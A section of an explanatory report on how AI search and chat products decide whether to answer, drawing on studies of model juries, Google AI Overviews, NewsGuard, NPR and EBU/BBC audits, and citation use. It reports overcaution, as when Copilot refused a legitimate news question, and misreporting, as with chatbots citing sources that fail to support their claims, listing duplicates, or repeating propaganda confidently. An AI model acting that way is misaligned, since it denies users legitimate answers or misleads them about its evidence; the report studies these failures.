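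Using different models helps more than sampling one model repeatedly, but it doesn't make the answers independent. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer each question once: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The table shows how often they were right when all four agreed. The numbers of wrong votes are calculated from Liu's published rates.

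| Questions | Right when unanimous | Unanimous but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 99.5% | 2 of about 425 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 76.9% | 6 of 26 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 70.2% | 143 of about 480 |

The last two rates may overstate how often the models shared an error. By majority vote, the panel got only 36.9% of the GPQA questions and 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, which is surprisingly low for models this strong. Faults in the grading or answer keys could have caused some correct unanimous answers to be counted as wrong. The GPQA rate is also based on only 26 unanimous votes.

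Liu calls the share of all questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. Requiring more agreement can't get rid of these errors, because the panel is already unanimous. They need two conditions: the models have to fail on the same questions, and they have to fail in the same way. For $M$ models, Liu estimates the floor as

$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-x)^M\right],$$

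where $x$ is the chance that a model gets a particular question right, which varies from question to question, and $s$ is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer.

Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.8% of questions. Under Liu's formula, that rises to about 11% with a correlation of 0.47 and about 18% with a correlation of 0.68. When all four are wrong, they will all choose the same tempting answer in only a sixteenth of cases if each chooses it half the time, but in about two thirds if each chooses it 90% of the time.

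Wrong answers to maths problems tend to differ from one another, but Liu found that the models shared conventions and rules of thumb on the science questions. For example, they gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one.

An operator can't rely on company names to tell which models err together. Jin and colleagues tried all 105 ways of dividing eight image-reading models into pairs. They ranked these groupings by how closely the paired models' errors matched, and pairing models by family came seventh.

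The models in Liu's panel and in Wang and colleagues' unanimous votes answered without retrieved documents. When several models answer from the same page, comparing their answers can reveal that one of them misread it, but their agreement can't add an evidence root. If all four models in Liu's panel read the altered passage about Mount Etna, they would probably agree that the volcano last erupted in 1997.

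## How do these checks perform in products people use?

Few companies explain what determines whether their products answer a question. An outside test can measure how often a product declines to answer and how often it is wrong, but without a description of the product's evidence check, nobody can tell how much the check affects those rates. A refusal could also result from a safety rule, a failed search or the model's training. The hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured in legal research tools apply to whole products, not to a particular check on the evidence.

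### A threshold that the provider describes

Gurubase, which sells assistants that answer from a company's own documents, discloses more than most vendors about how its assistants decide whether to answer. A model rates the relevance of each retrieved document from 0 to 100%, and the system combines the ratings into a "trust score" for the answer. If the score is below a threshold, the assistant says it doesn't have enough information. Gurubase suggests a threshold of about 70% for finance or healthcare and 50% for general education.

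This is mainly a relevance cutoff. The documentation also lists the number of sources and how well they agree as factors, but gives no formula or minimum. It says the score is not the probability that the answer is correct, yet the advice to users describes answers scoring 80% or more as "highly reliable". The altered passage about Mount Etna could easily receive such a score.

The documentation has no test results, so a customer can't tell how many errors a 70% threshold stops or how many right answers it withholds. The system does log each question it declines and what information was missing, which should reduce over-abstention by letting the customer add the missing document.

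### When Google shows no summary

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results and cite web pages. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google says it shows an overview when it expects to add something to the ordinary results and has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". It holds back on sensitive or fast-changing topics, but doesn't publish its criteria or thresholds.

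Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and 13.7% returned an overview. The rest may have lacked one for reasons other than weak evidence. Just over half of all the searches were about sport, and most were only a few words long, so a summary may have had little to add. Searches phrased as questions returned an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. The rate was 7.5% for politics but 26.6% for health, so Google doesn't treat all sensitive subjects alike.

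The researchers then split the overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the cited pages. It found no clear support for 11.0% of them. For 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed, and for the other 7.0%, no cited page addressed the claim. One overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, while its sources described a loop around it without entering orbit. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so between one and two lacked clear support.

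The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The researchers didn't read social media pages, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most cited sites, so they may have missed support for some claims. But people who reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts found two errors, both in Google's favor.

These figures don't show whether the gate works. Across 19 subjects, how often Google showed an overview was not significantly related to how many of the overview's claims lacked support, but 19 subjects are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. A proper test would compare the overviews Google shows with the ones it withholds, which only Google can see.

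Google seems to show AI summaries for news questions more often than it used to. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC report prepared by 22 public broadcasters, left out AI Overviews because Google often didn't show one for questions about current events, including most of the 30 planned for the study. A year later, Google showed an overview for 27 of 30 questions in a test by the American broadcaster NPR. The questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

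For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had, for example by asking why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Most of Google's overviews corrected the false story. Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries failed to correct the story.

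Bing therefore answered less often than Google and did worse when it answered. Fewer than 15 summaries are too few for a precise error rate, but they show that a product can decline often and still decline the wrong questions. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft, but this is little evidence of how it would handle similar questions that nobody has reported.

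A search engine that withholds a summary still shows links, so NPR also checked the links. The journalists counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically. By this standard, the summaries as a group failed more often than ordinary search results, and chatbots failed less often. On these questions, showing only links would have been better than showing the average summary. The comparison favors the links, because a page with one good link passes even if the user never clicks on it.

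Many statements in medical overviews also can't be checked against a source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 24,060 statements from Google's answers to medical questions. The researchers could score only 12,175, or 51%, against a cited page. The rest either had no citation, or cited at least one page that the researchers couldn't recover and had no support in the other cited pages. One overview included an instruction to keep a child awake that appeared in none of the cited pages.

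The researchers' automatic checker tended to be too strict. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human reviewers, the reviewers thought the source did support the statement. A more basic limit is that the method's support rates cover only about half of what a patient reads. An answer check that looked only at cited statements would have the same gap.

### Chatbots that answer instead of declining

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of eight AI search tools in early 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

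The tools were generally bad at declining to answer when they couldn't identify the article, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools also cited syndicated or copied versions of an article, which would inflate a source count. The researchers tested the tools from the outside, so they couldn't tell whether a tool had no check or one whose threshold was too low.

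Chatbots have since become much better at finding recent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Four of the six got more than 90% right. The questions had no option to abstain, so the test doesn't measure refusals. Multiple choice also makes the task easier. In a one-day comparison, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

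The researchers used language models to sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot hadn't found relevant text, which a sufficiency check might detect. In another 32.7%, it had found a relevant source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language sources that gave 10–12%.

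That answer could pass every check, including a two-source minimum if several English pages gave the same figure. It may be true, since the sources could be counting different groups of sailors, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

Chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered details in some questions, as a user might by misremembering a story. Models that had scored 88–96% on normal questions scored 19–70% on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The model that detected the mistake most often, 80% of the time, came second overall, behind one that detected it 59% of the time but was better at finding the right source.

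### Did fewer refusals bring more errors?

NewsGuard regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news and records whether each reply repeats the claim, debunks it or gives no answer. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* reports the first round, from 2024, and NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares two later rounds. The debunking rates for the later rounds are calculated from the other two rates.

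| Round | No answer | Repeated the claim | Debunked it | False share of replies that answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 2024 | 29% | 30% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 31% | 18% | 51% | 26% |
| August 2025 | 0% | 35% | 65% | 35% |

NewsGuard presents the last two rows as a trade-off, in which chatbots stopped declining to answer and their rate of false answers nearly doubled. Correct answers also increased, by 14 per 100 questions between August 2024 and August 2025, while false answers increased by 17. If nothing else had changed, answering every question would be better only if a false answer did less than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct answer did good.

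Compared with the first round, however, the chatbots in August 2025 gave only 5 more false answers per 100 questions and 24 more correct ones. On those figures, answering everything would be better unless a false answer did nearly five times as much harm as a correct one did good.

The two 2024 rounds had almost the same share of refusals, but their false rates differed by 12 points. So the false rate can change a lot for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as which claims NewsGuard chose. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested chatbots on only ten false claims in January 2026, and the chatbots repeated them just over 28% of the time. With so few claims, one or two unusually convincing ones could noticeably change the result.

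The evidence available to the chatbots also changed. NewsGuard explains that in 2024 they often declined to answer because the news was more recent than their training, and that by 2025 they could search the web but treated unreliable sites as credible. Refusals therefore fell as the chatbots' use of bad evidence rose. A chatbot with web search and a good check on its sources might have given most of the new correct answers and fewer of the false ones, but none of these rounds compared the same chatbot with and without such a check.

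The rates also don't describe ordinary use. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, some prompts imitate a curious user, but others imitate someone with a strong prior belief or someone trying to produce propaganda. When NPR used only neutral and leading questions in July 2026, chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time.

NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure in its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor*, reasoning that users need accurate information about the news. By this measure, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. This scoring gives developers the same incentive to reward guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise in ordinary benchmarks.

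The EBU and BBC study found that refusals and errors had both fallen. In 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources (31%), and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. No repeat of the study seems to have appeared in 2026. A July report in the trade publication Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the 2025 figures.

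The fairest comparison uses only the BBC's own ratings from the two rounds.

| BBC ratings | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 362 | 237 |
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
| Any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Significant inaccuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Too little context | 22% | 13% |

The drop from 51% to 37% is too large to put down to chance, but the drop in inaccuracy could be chance. There were too few refusals to explain either change. Even if the assistants had answered all 13 refused questions badly, the 51% figure would have risen by less than two points. Gemini made 12 of the 13 refusals and none in the second round. Its rate of significant inaccuracy fell from 46% to 25%, the biggest improvement of the four assistants.

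Several other things changed between the rounds. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones. Some of the underlying models were also new. The broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance for the second round, so it probably had fewer questions about breaking news, which are hard for assistants to answer. That alone could have improved the second round's results.

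When a chatbot starts answering questions it used to decline, the effect on its error rate depends on whether it can find good evidence for them. NewsGuard picks subjects on which false pages are common, while the broadcasters picked popular questions on which they had published reliable reports. Together, the audits don't support a fixed ratio of added errors to avoided refusals.

The few refusals that the EBU and BBC describe also had little to do with evidence. Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that it couldn't discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients. NRK had covered the story extensively, and the EBU and BBC suggest that the mention of abuse triggered a safety rule. Meanwhile, assistants answered questions when nobody yet knew the answer. A product can therefore refuse some questions without checking whether its sources are sufficient.

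### How people respond to refusals

The audits measure how often assistants decline to answer, but not whether users mind. A toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists both refusing legitimate news questions and sounding over-confident as errors. The broadcasters want assistants to admit uncertainty without refusing to discuss the subject.

Some indirect evidence comes from search. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied. If that is right, Google could withhold many more overviews with little loss to users. But the result is an average over all kinds of searches. People who don't get an overview also still get links, while someone whose chatbot declines to answer may get nothing and could be much more annoyed.

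An assistant can also answer and add a warning, but users may not see it. NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a story. Its warning that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. A note that an answer has only one source should therefore come before the answer, or at least beside it.

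ChatGPT did better when asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan. It wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Knowing that source is more useful to the reader than knowing how many pages repeat the numbers.

### How people respond to the number of sources

Users notice when an answer has few sources. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 21 people with or working towards a PhD tried Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com's chatbot and compared it with Google. They asked questions in their own field and about public debates, and described their reactions aloud. Nineteen of the 21 said the answers used too few sources. The tools displayed 4.3 sources per answer on average and cited only three of them.

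But participants rarely opened even those few sources. The table shows how many they hovered over and clicked on for each search.

| | Hovered over | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Bing Copilot | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| You.com | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Google | 11.8 | 3.8 |

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because Google shows many more links and people have to open them to find an answer. With the AI tools, participants also checked less when they were more likely to accept the answer anyway. They clicked on 0.5 sources on average when a question matched their own opinion and 1.7 when it went against it.

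More recent evidence suggests that ordinary users don't check much either. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and they may overstate how often they do.

If users want more sources but seldom open them, a developer can satisfy these users by showing more links, even if the links add no evidence. Thirteen of the 21 participants in Venkit and colleagues' study complained that tools listed sources they hadn't used in the answer. Twelve found separately numbered sources with the same content. In one example, Perplexity listed eight sources, many of them duplicates. The audit of Tencent's search assistant found the same weakness on a larger scale, with a third of answers relying on a single evidence root.

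A citation can reassure people who haven't read the source. In a study of 21 experts who asked questions about their own subjects, one participant said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." All 21 found citations that didn't support the statement beside them. People who know less about a subject would probably notice fewer of these errors.

The number of citations is also a weak guide to quality. Suzgun and colleagues compared how often each chatbot cited a source with how often it was right.

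| Chatbot | Replies with a citation | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, which could easily be chance with only six chatbots. The table also compares whole products, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer with five citations is more reliable than one with two. In Google's overviews, which had a median of eight references, Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the cited sites and whether those sites supported the claims. The sites were more credible on average than those in the ordinary results, but that didn't ensure the overviews reported them correctly.

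Users may care more about which sources an answer cites than how many. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, reports a survey that linked trust in AI answers to the news brands behind them. A familiar name can help users judge whether a source is reliable, but not whether the assistant has represented it accurately. For example, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk by citing a Radio France programme, but the programme was satire and the link led to a video from a British newspaper.

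These studies show that users often rely on citations without checking them, and that those citations often fail to support the text. They don't measure how much each extra citation raises trust, because none of them showed people the same answer with different numbers of citations. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking one answer could take several hours, and some found that Perplexity listed so many sources that checking became harder. For most readers, a short list of sources that each support a specific claim would be more useful than a long list.
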